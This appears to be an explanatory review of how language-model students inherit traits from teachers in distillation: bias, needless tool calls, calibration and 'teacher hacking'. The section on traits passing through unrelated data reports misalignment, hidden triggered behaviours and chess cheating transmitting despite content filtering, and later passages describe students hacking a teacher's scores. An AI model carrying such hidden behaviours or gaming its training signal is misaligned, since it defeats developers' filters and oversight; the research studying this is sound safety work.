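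Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, planted a bias in a teacher and found it in 69.4 per cent of the teacher's targeted responses and 76.9 per cent of the student's. This is amplification in the strict sense, because the student showed the teacher's own bias more often than the teacher did. However, a bias planted by an attacker may not behave like one that a model picks up by accident.

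The evidence that small students are more biased than their teachers is stronger than the evidence that distillation is the cause. Comparing a small student with its larger teacher mixes the effect of distillation with the effect of size. Compared with models of the same size trained without a teacher, distilled students are sometimes more biased and sometimes less. A developer choosing between these two ways of training a small model needs the same-size comparison.

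### Stereotypes that the teacher didn't have

A student's answers can become more stereotyped even if it hasn't copied a stereotype from its teacher. In *What the Abstention Option Measures*, Rath (2026) tested small distilled language models on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social groups. Some questions give too little information to answer. For example, if a text mentions only that an old man and a young man were in a computer shop, and the question is which of them was bad with technology, the right answer is "unknown".

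In one pair of models, the student gave stereotyped answers to many questions it had previously declined. The teacher gave the stereotyped answer to only 4.9 per cent of those questions and declined 94.6 per cent. So the student had mostly stopped declining, and the teacher's bias explains little of the change.

Some of the change is also noise. Before any distillation, rerunning this student with different random seeds turned 27 per cent of its refusals into stereotyped answers. Rath therefore compared distillation with ordinary fine-tuning on human-written answers to the same prompts. Distilled students kept slightly fewer of their original refusals than fine-tuned students did, by a few percentage points, and only where the original model had declined reliably.

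An apparent reduction in bias can be just as misleading. One distilled student seemed to improve by 20 points on questions where the text contradicts the stereotype. But it chose a person on only 60 per cent of those questions, down from 99, and picked "unknown" on the rest. Among the questions where it chose a person, the improvement was less than 5 points, and its accuracy had fallen by a third.

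Rath tried the obvious fix, adding examples of declining to answer to the training data, but this introduced a new bias. Even when these examples made up only 1 per cent of the data, students learned to pick "unknown" whenever it was an option. They picked it on up to 95 per cent of science questions, where it was never correct. Without that option, they answered as accurately as before.

### Needless tool calls

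A student can also acquire a habit that none of its teachers has. In *When Top-K Misses the Decision* (2026), a student learned from two teachers by on-policy distillation. One teacher specialised in calling tools, such as a search function, and scored the student's text on prompts that needed a tool. The other specialised in replying directly and scored the rest. Half of the test cases needed a tool.

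| Model (all figures in per cent) | Needless tool calls | Required calls made | Correct decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.2 | 68.5 | 80.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on both tasks | 4.9 | 75.5 | 85.3 |
| Distilled from two teachers | 14.2 | 91.5 | 88.6 |
| Distilled, with the student's likely tokens included | 7.4 | 87.0 | 89.8 |

Distillation gave better decisions overall than fine-tuning, but the student called a tool needlessly almost three times as often. The average doesn't show this because the student gained more on required calls than it lost elsewhere.

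Part of the cause was that, to save computing, training used only the teacher's 32 most probable tokens at each position. On all 500 prompts checked, the tool teacher gave the highest probability to the token that opens a tool call, so training raised that token's probability in the student. The other teacher gave the token so little probability that it reached the top 32 on only 0.4 per cent of prompts, so training almost never directly lowered it. A developer checking the method would have seen nothing wrong, because those 32 tokens held 99.99 per cent of the teacher's probability.

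When the experimenters put the missing token back into the loss, needless calls fell from 14.2 to 3.7 per cent. Adding a different token of similar probability barely changed the rate, which is good evidence that the omission contributed to the drift. But the share of required calls that the student made also fell, by 12.4 percentage points. A milder remedy, shown in the last row of the table, compared the models on the student's 32 most probable tokens as well as the teacher's. It kept more of the required calls but made each training step 16 per cent slower.

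### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers often filter a teacher's text before training a student on it, but the student can still pick up the teacher's traits even when the filter catches everything it looks for. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (*Nature*, 2026), Cloud, Le and colleagues prompted a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A copy of the original model trained on those numbers named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. Misalignment passed to students in the same way. A misaligned teacher wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, and a filter removed every wrong answer and every visible sign of misalignment, which came to 56 per cent of the text. After training on the rest, the student still gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about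 8 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent for students of aligned teachers. Cloud and colleagues call this subliminal learning. In their language-model experiments, it worked reliably only when teacher and student started from the same model or a closely matched one. They prove that if both start from the same weights, a small training step towards the teacher's output on any data moves the student towards the teacher in general, or at worst not away from it. Filtering by content can't prevent this because the signal doesn't depend on the text's meaning, so a developer also needs to know which model wrote the text.

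Later work suggests that a shared starting point matters a great deal but is not strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, repeated the number experiment thousands of times with small models. They counted the runs in which the student's probability of naming the teacher's animal rose above that of every control student:

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs, points |
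|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different model families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The medians exclude every run that failed to beat the controls, so they overstate the typical effect between different models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between larger OLMo and Qwen models in a test with three animals. An effect as small and irregular as the one Tang and colleagues measured would be easy to miss in so few runs.

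Traits other than animal preferences can also pass this way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) used unrelated data to pass on a newly learned skill, hidden behaviours that appear only when triggered, and a tendency to cheat at chess. How much passed depended heavily on the set-up, and the student was worse than its teacher at the new skill.

On-policy distillation can also pass on a trait through the teacher's scores on the student's text. Tang and colleagues had the student write all the text, removed any that mentioned the animal the teacher preferred, and trained with reverse KL. The student still picked up the preference, even though reverse KL weights each token by the student's own probability for it, which slows the learning of rare tokens. Filtering the text does not change the teacher's scores, which include a probability for "bear" even where the text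 has a different word. In a related test with forward KL, leaving animal names out of the loss sharply reduced the transfer but did not end it.

Some of the hidden signal is simply how often the teacher writes each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, which destroyed any pattern in their order. In the Pythia models, 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer remained, so number frequencies carried much of the preference. In the OLMo models, only 5 to 36 per cent remained, so checking number frequencies would have missed most of the signal.

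## Does a student inherit its teacher's confidence?

A student can also copy how confident its teacher is. If the teacher is overconfident, the student will tend to be overconfident too. Even if the teacher's confidence exactly matches its accuracy, a student that copies it can still be overconfident, because the student may be wrong more often than the teacher.

### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 90 per cent of the answers it gives with 90 per cent confidence are correct. The confidence can be the probability the model assigns to its answer or a figure it writes out, such as "Confidence: 0.9". The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy. Allahyar, White and colleagues (2026), in *GLiDE*, write it as

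$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\big|$$

N is the number of answers, and n_b is the number in bin b. For the answers in bin b, acc(b) is the share that are correct, and conf(b) is the average confidence.

Suppose a teacher and its student each answer 100 questions and claim 90 per cent confidence every time. The teacher gets 85 right and the student 60. All the answers fall into one bin, so the sum has a single term:

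- Teacher: |0.85 − 0.90| = 0.05
- Student: |0.60 − 0.90| = 0.30

The student has copied the confidence without the competence, and its gap is 30 points against the teacher's 5.

ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, so researchers often also report average confidence minus accuracy. In that average, overconfidence on some answers can cancel out underconfidence on others. Suppose a model assigns 90 per cent confidence to half its answers and 30 per cent to the rest, and is right 60 per cent of the time in each half. Its average confidence equals its accuracy, but its ECE is 0.30.

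A low ECE doesn't make confidence useful either. If the student in the example gave 60 per cent confidence for every answer, its ECE would be zero, but the scores wouldn't help a user tell its good answers from its bad ones. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) warns that the choice of bins can change the ranking of models and that small samples push ECE upwards.

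### Bad confidence, and confidence that fits only the teacher

The simplest case is an overconfident teacher. *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026) describes one whose confidence on algebra problems averaged 74.5 per cent, although it got only 44.7 per cent right. A student trained on its probabilities was 48 per cent confident and 26.6 per cent right, so it took on most of the gap. The remedy was to train a small classifier, called a probe, on the teacher's internal activity and use the probe's probabilities as soft targets instead. The probe's confidence (52 per cent) was close to its accuracy (50.3 per cent), and its student was 35.5 per cent confident and 29.4 per cent right.

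A well-calibrated teacher can also produce an overconfident student. For example, a student might be unable to tell apart two equally common kinds of yes-or-no question, one where the answer is "yes" 95 per cent of the time and another where it is "yes" 5 per cent of the time. The teacher can tell them apart, so it gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 or 0.05 and is right 95 per cent of the time.

A student trained on those probabilities does best by averaging them, which gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 on every question. It is right only half the time, but it is calibrated. Now suppose the teacher writes its answer followed by "Confidence: 0.95". The student sees the same figure in every example and learns to write it. It is still right only half the time, so its stated confidence exceeds its accuracy by 45 percentage points. Unlike the teacher's probability for "yes", which described the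 question, the written figure described the teacher's own success rate, which the student doesn't match.

Under reverse KL, even the teacher's probabilities can mislead a student like this. The student minimizes its loss by giving the geometric mean of those probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1. Suppose the teacher correctly gives "yes" a probability of 0.99 on one kind of question and 0.5 on the other. Under forward KL, the student learns the true average, 0.745. Reverse KL gives √(0.99 × 0.5) = 0.704 for "yes" and √(0.01 × 0.5) = 0.071 for "no", which rescale to 0.91 and 0.09. The student is then 16 points too confident, though its teacher was not overconfident.

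Allahyar and colleagues trained four GLiDE models to match the full probabilities of a larger, 27-billion-parameter teacher on 3.4 million questions. These models choose from a list of answers without writing out any reasoning.

| Model | Benchmark score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 27B (teacher) | 73.37 | 2.1% |
| 9B | 62.48 | 1.7% |
| 2B | 43.72 | 6.6% |
| 0.8B | 36.36 | 7.6% |
| 0.4B | 33.84 | 4.9% |

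Three of the four students were worse calibrated than the teacher, but the 9B student was slightly better. The 0.4B model has a different design, which may be why it breaks the pattern. Separating the effect of distillation from that of size would require versions of these models trained only on true answers.

### When soft targets improve calibration

Soft targets help most when the student gets the teacher's full probabilities and those probabilities are well calibrated. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Scaling Laws* that students trained on the teacher's full distribution were calibrated against real text, while students trained only on its top choice were not. Keeping only the top choice teaches the student to be certain when its teacher is not, as with the question about Australia's capital.

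Keeping several top tokens causes a milder form of the same error. Suppose a teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2 and spreads the other 0.3 over thousands of rare ones. If the developer keeps only the top two and rescales them to sum to 1, the 0.5 becomes 0.71. In *Sparse Logit Sampling*, Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) prove that this shortcut gives the student a biased estimate of the teacher's probabilities, and they report that it worsens calibration. They instead sample tokens at random and weight them so that the targets match the teacher's probabilities on average. Training on these samples took less than 10 per cent longer than ordinary training without a teacher.

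Allahyar and colleagues built their 27B teacher from GLiDE V1.2, which was itself a student of several other models. GLiDE V1.2 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 2.0 per cent with no correction after training, the lowest of the ten top-ranked models on its leaderboard. Soft targets may explain only part of this low error, because the model's loss also gave the true answers a weight of 30 per cent, and the experiment that replaced true labels with soft targets measured accuracy, not calibration. The ECE also varied by subject, from 1.8 per cent on language tasks to 7.5 per cent on knowledge questions.

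Some training methods can partly correct the overconfidence a student would inherit from its teacher. In *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026), image classifiers learned from their teachers using mixup, which blends pairs of training images. Students of well-calibrated teachers kept that calibration, and the student of an accurate but overconfident teacher was better calibrated than the teacher. Without such methods, a student's calibration is less predictable. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) warns that matching a teacher's probabilities transfers accuracy but not necessarily calibration, and Nagarajan and colleagues found that students typically exaggerated their teacher's confidence.

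*Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)* (2026) argues that a student trained on soft targets should be tested on whether it reproduces the teacher's probabilities, and that comparing it with true labels is less relevant. For someone relying on the student's answers, the comparison with true labels matters more, because a student could pass the first test perfectly by copying a teacher that is 30 points overconfident.

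### What one response per prompt leaves out

Developers can estimate the teacher's probabilities by sampling many answers to each prompt, but many collect just one. If the teacher from the Australian example answers once, the training data contain either "Sydney" or "Canberra", and the student that best fits the data is certain of that answer. With three answers, there is a 37 per cent chance that they all agree (0.7³ + 0.3³), leaving no trace of the teacher's doubt in the data. With five answers, the chance is 17 per cent. Similar prompts can supply some of the missing information, as they did for the student of the careless mammal teacher, but a one-off fact has no similar prompts.

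Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, distinguish two kinds of variation that training on a single teacher answer per prompt can distort. The spread of one student's answers should match the teacher's, while the variation between students distilled separately from the same teacher should be small. For linear regression, they prove that the variation between students grows in proportion to the noise in the teacher's answers, and that averaging k answers per prompt divides this variation by k.

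The language-model tests were small. They used biomedical questions, with GPT-2 as the teacher and the smaller DistilGPT2 as the student. When students trained on one sampled response per prompt, their answers varied less than the teacher's. But in another test, 20 students started from identical weights and trained on identical teacher text, and each student's answers varied very slightly more than the teacher's. So training on a single response doesn't always make a student's answers less varied than the teacher's.

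Cui and Pei then tried three remedies. The simplest trains the student on several responses per prompt. Another averages the responses into one target. Variance-weighting also mixes in the student's own estimate, with more weight on whichever model varies less:

$$w_{\text{teacher}} = \frac{1/\sigma_T^2}{1/\sigma_T^2 + 1/\sigma_S^2}$$

Here σ_T² and σ_S² are the variances of the teacher's and student's answers. If σ_T² is 1 and σ_S² is 4, the teacher's weight is 0.8.

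In the table, similarity compares the student's answers with the true ones, and noise match (R²) measures how well the teacher's variation from prompt to prompt predicts the student's. Higher is better for both. Excess noise is how much noisier the student is than a model fine-tuned directly, without distillation.

| Training | Similarity to true answers | Noise match | Excess noise |
|---|---|---|---|
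| One response | 0.319 | 0.071 | 0.173 |
| Five responses | 0.353 | 0.138 | 0.152 |
| Five responses, averaged | 0.365 | 0.144 | 0.136 |
| Five responses, variance-weighted | 0.365 | 0.152 | 0.139 |

The remedies recovered some accuracy and roughly doubled the noise match, but even the best noise match, 0.152, was low and about the same as with direct fine-tuning (0.151). Variation between students was 0.015 with one response and 0.017 with five, although it provably falls in linear models.

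Variance-weighting also favors a consistent teacher even when that teacher is wrong, a weakness these tests don't cover. A teacher that always classes whales as fish has no variance on that question, so it would get all the weight there.

In *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026) used 32 answers per prompt to train a small network to predict, before a language model answers, how widely its answers will vary in meaning. On TriviaQA, the network's prediction ranked a wrong answer as riskier than a right one 70.8 per cent of the time, about the same as measuring the variation directly from 32 fresh answers (69.9 per cent). A comparable network trained on whether the model's answers were correct did better, at 77.1 per cent.

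### A teacher that has seen the answer

A teacher's confidence is most mismatched with its student's ability when the teacher has been given the answer. In on-policy self-distillation, teacher and student are essentially the same model, but the teacher's prompt includes extra information, such as a worked solution, that the student learns to do without. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Certainty* that this makes the student overconfident.

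Suppose a model solves a chemistry problem in 3 attempts out of 10 unaided, and in 9 out of 10 with a worked solution in front of it. An honest teacher would state a confidence of 0.9, but the student should state 0.3. Write μ(x) for the student's chance of success on problem x and μ_T(x, z) for the teacher's chance when it also has information z. Zhang and colleagues prove three results:

- The student can't work out μ_T(x, z) from the problem alone, because it depends on z. Its best estimate is an average over the possible z, and if z helped and misled in balance, that average would be μ(x).
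- Developers choose z because it helps, so the average of μ_T(x, z) is higher than μ(x). A student that learns this average is overconfident.
- Extra information makes the teacher's probabilities more concentrated on average. Zhang and colleagues argue that reverse KL then makes the student's probabilities too sharp as well.

The sharpening is plausible but not inevitable. The student can't tell different values of z apart, just as it couldn't tell the questions apart in the earlier example. There, the teacher's probabilities were 0.99 and 0.5, and reverse KL made the student overconfident. If they were 0.95 and 0.05, the student would settle on 0.5, which is correct.

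Zhang and colleagues tested two methods, SDFT and SDPO, on chemistry questions and on choosing software tools, and asked the models to state their confidence after each answer. The teacher gets a reference answer in SDFT and a successful attempt by the student in SDPO. Each cell shows average confidence, then accuracy, in per cent.

| Model and task | Before | After SDFT | After SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
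| Qwen3 8B, chemistry | 89.7 / 31.0 | 97.2 / 49.1 | 93.5 / 80.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, tools | 97.1 / 64.7 | 99.6 / 67.6 | 97.3 / 66.2 |
| Olmo 3 7B, chemistry | 83.1 / 33.8 | 88.2 / 45.2 | 94.9 / 63.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B, tools | 91.1 / 54.4 | 98.1 / 67.6 | 98.5 / 68.0 |

Confidence rose in all eight comparisons, as the argument predicts, but accuracy rose more each time, so the gap between them shrank. Zhang and colleagues' own figures contradict their claim that distillation makes overconfidence worse. The models were badly overconfident before distillation, and most of that overconfidence remained afterward.

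After SDFT, Qwen3's confidence figures also became nearly useless for telling correct tool choices from wrong ones. It gave a correct choice strictly higher confidence than a wrong one only 8.5 per cent of the time, down from 39.6 per cent before, because it gave almost every choice near-certain confidence. Of the other three SDFT students, two improved on this measure and one got worse.

Some of the high confidence may also come from a sample response in the SDFT teacher's prompt for the tool task. The sample ends with "Confidence: 1.0", and the teacher may be copying that number. The experiments don't separate this effect from the effect of knowing the answer.

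### Using the student's own success rate

The remedy, CaOPD, keeps the teacher's guidance on how to answer but replaces its confidence with the student's own success rate. The student attempts each problem several times, and an automatic checker marks the attempts. If 3 of 8 are right, the target confidence is 0.375. That number replaces the confidence in both the student's response and the teacher's prompt, and training then proceeds as usual. The training signal for the reasoning hardly changes, because the reasoning comes before the confidence in the text. Eight attempts were enough in practice, and SDPO already generates several.

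| Model and task | ECE, SDFT → with remedy | ECE, SDPO → with remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, chemistry | 48.6 → 26.6 | 15.7 → 14.1 |
| Qwen3 8B, tools | 32.1 → 22.8 | 29.8 → 13.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B, chemistry | 42.9 → 17.6 | 28.6 → 24.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B, tools | 30.4 → 17.7 | 31.4 → 18.0 |

Calibration improved every time, and accuracy never fell by more than 0.4 points. The students were still far from calibrated, though. After SDFT with the remedy, Qwen3's ECE on the tool task was 22.8 points. Its average confidence (69.9 per cent) was close to its accuracy (70.6 per cent) only because overconfidence on some answers offset underconfidence on others.

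The main alternative is reinforcement learning with a penalty for miscalibration. On chemistry, two such methods gave Qwen3 ECEs of 14.3 and 15.1 points, with accuracies of 65.8 and 61.6 per cent. SDPO with the remedy had about the same ECE but reached 80.3 per cent accuracy.

The benefit carried over only partly to a new subject. When Qwen3 was trained on tools and tested on chemistry, its ECE was 35.8 points with the remedy and 59.9 without it. The remedy did not make the model any better at giving its correct answers higher confidence than its wrong ones.

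Where no automatic checker exists, Zhang and colleagues count how many of the student's attempts agree with an answer from the teacher. This worked nearly as well with SDFT, giving Qwen3 an ECE of 27.1 points on chemistry and 24.0 on tools. The teacher in these tests had a reference answer. With an ordinary teacher, a student that had inherited a systematic error would agree with the teacher on all eight attempts and learn full confidence in the wrong answer.

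Allahyar and colleagues applied a similar idea to refusals. To decide when GLiDE should choose "I don't know" on knowledge questions, they used the student's own confidence before that stage of training, not its teachers' uncertainty. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-14B to state its confidence and also found that the source of the confidence labels determined the pattern a student learned, even outside the subject it trained on.

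### Distilled agents

We can learn little about an agent's chance of completing a task with many steps from its confidence at each step. Suppose an agent is right 90 per cent of the time at each of two steps and reports 90 per cent confidence each time, so it is perfectly calibrated at each step. It gets both steps right 90 per cent of the time if its errors always occur together, but only 80 per cent of the time if they never do.

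Distillation adds another problem, which Lin and colleagues call the calibration-transfer gap. Take an estimator R̂ that looks at the history h_t of a task up to step t and predicts the chance of success, and suppose it is calibrated on the teacher's runs. The gap is its largest error on the student's runs:

$$\Delta = \sup_c \Big|\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{student's runs}}\big[\,Y \mid \hat{R}(h_t) = c\,\big] - c \,\Big|$$

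Suppose the teacher recovers from a failed search and finishes the task 80 per cent of the time, while the student does so 50 per cent of the time. If an estimator predicts an 80 per cent chance of success only in this situation, that prediction is 30 points too high for the student. The student may also get into situations that the teacher never met, where nobody has checked the estimator.

On-policy distillation might narrow this gap because it trains the student on its own histories, but Lin and colleagues found no study that had tested this. None of the 120 papers in their core collection compared a distilled agent's predictions of overall success with the results of its own completed runs. Zhang and colleagues came close, but they asked for one confidence figure per response and left step-by-step confidence to future work.

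Lin and colleagues tested four models as agents on tasks of up to 50 steps, but did not study distillation. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Measuring calibration across all steps together also hid overconfidence late in a task, so a developer checking a distilled agent would need to measure early and late steps separately.

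## What is teacher hacking, and what did the first experiments show?

Most of the experiments so far compared a student before and after distillation, but teacher hacking concerns what happens during training. A student can keep getting closer to its teacher throughout a run while getting closer to the truth only at first, then moving away from it. A developer can usually measure only the distance from the teacher, so the whole run looks like progress.

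### The definition

Tiapkin and colleagues introduced the term and defined it formally. Write p_s^(k) for the student's distribution over responses at step k of training, p_t for the teacher's and ρ for the true one. For some chosen measure of distance, the student shows teacher hacking if

$$\text{dist}\big(p_s^{(k)}, p_t\big)\ \text{decreases while}\ \text{dist}\big(p_s^{(k)}, \rho\big)\ \text{increases, as } k \to \infty$$

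In practice nobody trains forever, so they look for this pattern in the later part of a long run.

Suppose good summaries of a certain kind of news article mention a person's age half the time. The teacher mentions it 70 per cent of the time, and the student starts at 20 per cent and gradually learns to match the teacher.

| Student's probability of mentioning the age | Forward KL from the teacher | KL from the truth |
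|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.583 | 0.223 |
| 0.35 | 0.253 | 0.047 |
| 0.50 | 0.082 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.022 | 0.020 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.087 |

The student reaches the correct answer, 0.5, before it reaches the teacher's answer. Every later step towards the teacher's answer increases the student's error.

This student still ends with a smaller error than it started with (0.087 against 0.223), so a run can count as teacher hacking even if distillation helped overall. Whether it counts also depends on where the student starts. A student that began at 0.9 would get closer to both the teacher and the truth until it reached 0.7, so there would be no teacher hacking, even though its final error would be the same.

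Tiapkin and colleagues also describe teacher hacking informally, as a student exploiting its teacher's imperfections. Their definition is broader, since it includes the student in the table, which only copies its teacher. Some later work is closer to the informal description. *Mismatch Matters* (2026) uses "student-induced teacher hacking" for students that write text that is easy for their teacher to predict, and *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) treats the teacher's scores as a reward that a student can hack.

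### An oracle in place of the truth

Nobody knows the true distribution of good summaries, so nobody can measure a student's distance from it. Tiapkin and colleagues got around this by choosing a model as the oracle and defining its probabilities as correct. They used Flan-T5-XL, which has 3 billion parameters and can follow instructions. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had used the same approach to study reward models.

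The experiment had four steps:

1. The oracle wrote responses to real prompts from three data sets: news articles to summarise (XSum), English sentences to translate into German (WMT-14) and a broad collection of tasks called Natural Instructions. It answered 25,000, 50,000 and 100,000 prompts respectively, although a table of settings in the paper gives 100,000 for XSum as well.
2. The teacher and the student each trained on the oracle's responses. Both were T5 models, which came in sizes of 77 million, 250 million and 800 million parameters. The experimenters kept the version of each that was closest to the oracle on held-out prompts, meaning prompts set aside from training.
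3. The student then learned from the teacher on a larger set of prompts (200,000, 450,000 and 500,000), matching the teacher's full next-token probabilities. The oracle played no part in this training.
4. Throughout the third step, the experimenters used held-out prompts to measure the student's distance from the teacher, which they call the proxy metric, and its distance from the oracle, the golden metric.

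The teacher was imperfect for ordinary reasons. It was smaller than the oracle and had seen a limited number of the oracle's responses.

With forward KL, the golden metric adds up the mismatch at every token of a response that the oracle wrote:

$$\text{golden metric} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \text{oracle}} \sum_{i} \text{KL}\big(\text{oracle}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i}) \,\|\, \text{student}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i})\big)$$

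The proxy metric has the same form, with the teacher in place of the oracle. Both metrics are sums over a whole response, so they are much larger than the KL values for single choices in the table above. A 30-token summary with an average mismatch of 0.6 per token would score 18.

Tiapkin and colleagues compared offline distillation, which used one teacher response per prompt, with two online versions that generated new responses during training. The teacher wrote the responses in one online version, and the student wrote them in the other. Most runs lasted 50 epochs, each covering as many examples as there were prompts. The online runs reused the same prompts in every epoch but with new responses. For XSum, the student trained on 10 million different responses online and 200,000 offline.

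### What happened over 50 epochs

The main test used the 800-million-parameter teacher, the 250-million-parameter student and news summaries. When the student trained on the fixed set of responses, the proxy metric kept falling, while the golden metric fell at first and then rose. Plotting the golden metric against the proxy metric gives a U-shaped curve, which Tiapkin and colleagues consider the clearest sign of teacher hacking. With fresh responses from either the teacher or the student, both metrics fell throughout.

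The translation and instruction tasks showed the same overall pattern, although the proxy metric sometimes levelled off in the offline runs. The table gives the lowest golden metric that the students reached on each task. The values are approximate because they were read off the published plots.

| Task | Fixed responses | Fresh responses |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising (XSum) | 18.8 | 16.8 |
| Translating (WMT-14) | 22.6 | 21.7 |
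| Natural Instructions | 4.9 | 4.6 |

On XSum, the rise after the low point was at most about 1, smaller than the gap of 2 between the low points for fixed and fresh responses. So a developer who trained on fixed responses and stopped at the ideal moment would have avoided teacher hacking but still ended up with a worse student than one who sampled fresh responses. Much of the benefit of fresh responses is that the student keeps learning from them for longer.

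The golden metric stayed stable when the student made only one to three passes through the fixed data, and Tiapkin and colleagues recommend short training as one way to avoid teacher hacking.

The choice of loss made little difference. The experimenters repeated the XSum comparison with reverse KL and with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each model with an even mixture of the two, and changed the metrics to match. With both losses, fixed responses led to teacher hacking and fresh ones did not. Reverse KL had sharply slowed the spread of rare errors in the experiments by Li and colleagues, where the student wrote the training text. It did not prevent teacher hacking here when the student trained repeatedly on the teacher's text.

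Noise is unlikely to explain these results, because the golden metric rose in every offline comparison across three tasks, three losses and several model sizes. However, the published curves are smoothed, the paper reports no repeat runs with different random seeds, and a rise of 1 on a base of 19 is small.

The experiments measured only distances between probability distributions. They didn't test whether the summaries got less accurate or whether a reader would have preferred the earlier ones, so it is hard to say what the rise means for someone reading them. In an overview for general readers, though, Tiapkin and colleagues describe the offline student as learning "shortcuts instead of real language skills".

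### More varied data

Fresh responses are expensive because a model has to keep writing throughout training, so Tiapkin and colleagues also tried cheaper remedies.

The researchers first tested how much the variety of prompts matters when the total number of responses is fixed. For XSum, they compared the standard offline set of 200,000 prompts with one response each to sets of 100,000 prompts with two responses each and 40,000 prompts with five each. Training on fewer prompts made the golden metric worse, although the training loss and the proxy metric were almost the same for all three sets. The same happened on Natural Instructions. On translation, variety made almost no difference, perhaps because the sentences were short and similar.

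A developer who can't get more prompts can have the teacher answer each one several times. Compared with the ordinary fixed set, two or three responses per prompt improved both metrics on XSum, though less than fresh teacher responses did. On the other two tasks, the golden metric improved, especially for translation, but the proxy metric improved only slightly. The students trained for the same number of steps in each case, so the gain came from seeing less repetition.

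The third remedy was to mix fixed and fresh text. For each batch of training examples, the software drew from the fixed set with probability α and otherwise had the student write new responses:

| Share of batches written by the student | Golden metric late in training |
|---|---|
| 0% | Rises |
| 10% | Levels off |
| 50% | No teacher hacking |
| 90% | Almost the same as with 100% |

Over 50 epochs of XSum, a 10 per cent share of new responses comes to about a million, five times as many as in the whole fixed set. Tripling the fixed set takes only 400,000 extra responses. Tiapkin and colleagues did not compare the remedies using equal amounts of compute. The student's responses take less compute to generate than the teacher's because the student is smaller, though the teacher must still score them.

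More teacher text doesn't always help. *Rethinking Knowledge Distillation for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested this in models that produce text by gradually filling in or correcting a whole passage. Small students were trained with forward KL on fixed collections of their teacher's text, and a separate model, GPT-2, scored how natural the students' own text was. A student with 93 million parameters did best with 300 million tokens and got worse with 500 million and a billion. Each larger collection contained the smaller ones, so a change in the kind of text didn't cause the decline.

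The loss seems to have been part of the problem there. On the same 300 million tokens, the student scored 25.23 with forward KL and 20.71 with its teacher's own training method (lower is better). GPT-2's score is a crude proxy for the truth, and these models work very differently from T5. Still, the result is a reason to check a student at several data sizes rather than assume the largest is safest.

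### Detecting it without an oracle

Outside an experiment, a developer has no golden metric. Tiapkin and colleagues suggest a warning sign that needs only the proxy metric. In the online runs, the proxy metric roughly followed a power law in the number of epochs k:

$$\text{proxy}(k) \approx a\,k^{-b} \qquad\text{so}\qquad \log \text{proxy}(k) \approx \log a - b \log k$$

A power law is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic scales. If the proxy metric is 16 after one epoch and 12 after four, it has fallen by a quarter while the training time quadrupled. The power law predicts that it falls by a quarter again, to 9, after 16 epochs. If the measured value is 11, the student is learning more slowly than the law predicts.

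In the offline runs, the proxy metric followed such a line at first, then departed from it at about the time teacher hacking appeared. A developer could therefore fit a line to the early epochs and suspect teacher hacking if later measurements lie above it.

This is a useful hint but far from a reliable test. Tiapkin and colleagues don't say how large a departure should count, or how often the sign gives a false alarm. A student too small to get any closer to its teacher would also depart from the line. The sign may also understate the harm. In the experiment on prompt variety, the three data sets produced nearly identical proxy curves but different amounts of harm, so a departure can't show a developer how badly something has gone wrong.

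### Is it just overfitting?

Overfitting happens when a model learns the particular examples in its training set at the expense of new ones. Since teacher hacking appeared only when the student trained on the same responses over and over, overfitting is the obvious suspect. Tiapkin and colleagues distinguish the two by the proxy metric, which they measure on prompts that the student never trained on:

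| | Training loss | Proxy metric (held-out) | Golden metric (held-out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful distillation | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Overfitting | Falls | Rises or stops falling | Rises or stops falling |
| Teacher hacking | Falls | Falls | Rises |

In teacher hacking, a student keeps getting better at imitating its teacher but stops getting closer to the truth. This differs from overfitting, where the student fails to learn the teacher's behaviour beyond its training examples.

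Whether a run counts as teacher hacking or ordinary overfitting can depend on a small change in the slope of the proxy curve. When the 800-million-parameter teacher taught the smallest student in the offline run, the proxy metric rose slightly. Tiapkin and colleagues classed this as ordinary overfitting and suggest that the large difference in size between the two models may be the reason. When the 250-million-parameter teacher taught the same student, the proxy metric levelled off, and they classed this as teacher hacking, although their definition requires the proxy metric to fall. The golden metric rose in both cases.

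The online runs are the best evidence on what causes the golden metric to rise in the offline runs. They used the same flawed teacher, prompts and number of training steps, but the metric never rose. The teacher's flaws alone therefore can't explain the offline rise, and reusing a finite set of responses must have contributed to it.

In these experiments, teacher hacking needed both a flawed teacher and repeated data. If the teacher matched the oracle perfectly, the proxy and golden metrics would be equal, so one couldn't fall while the other rose.

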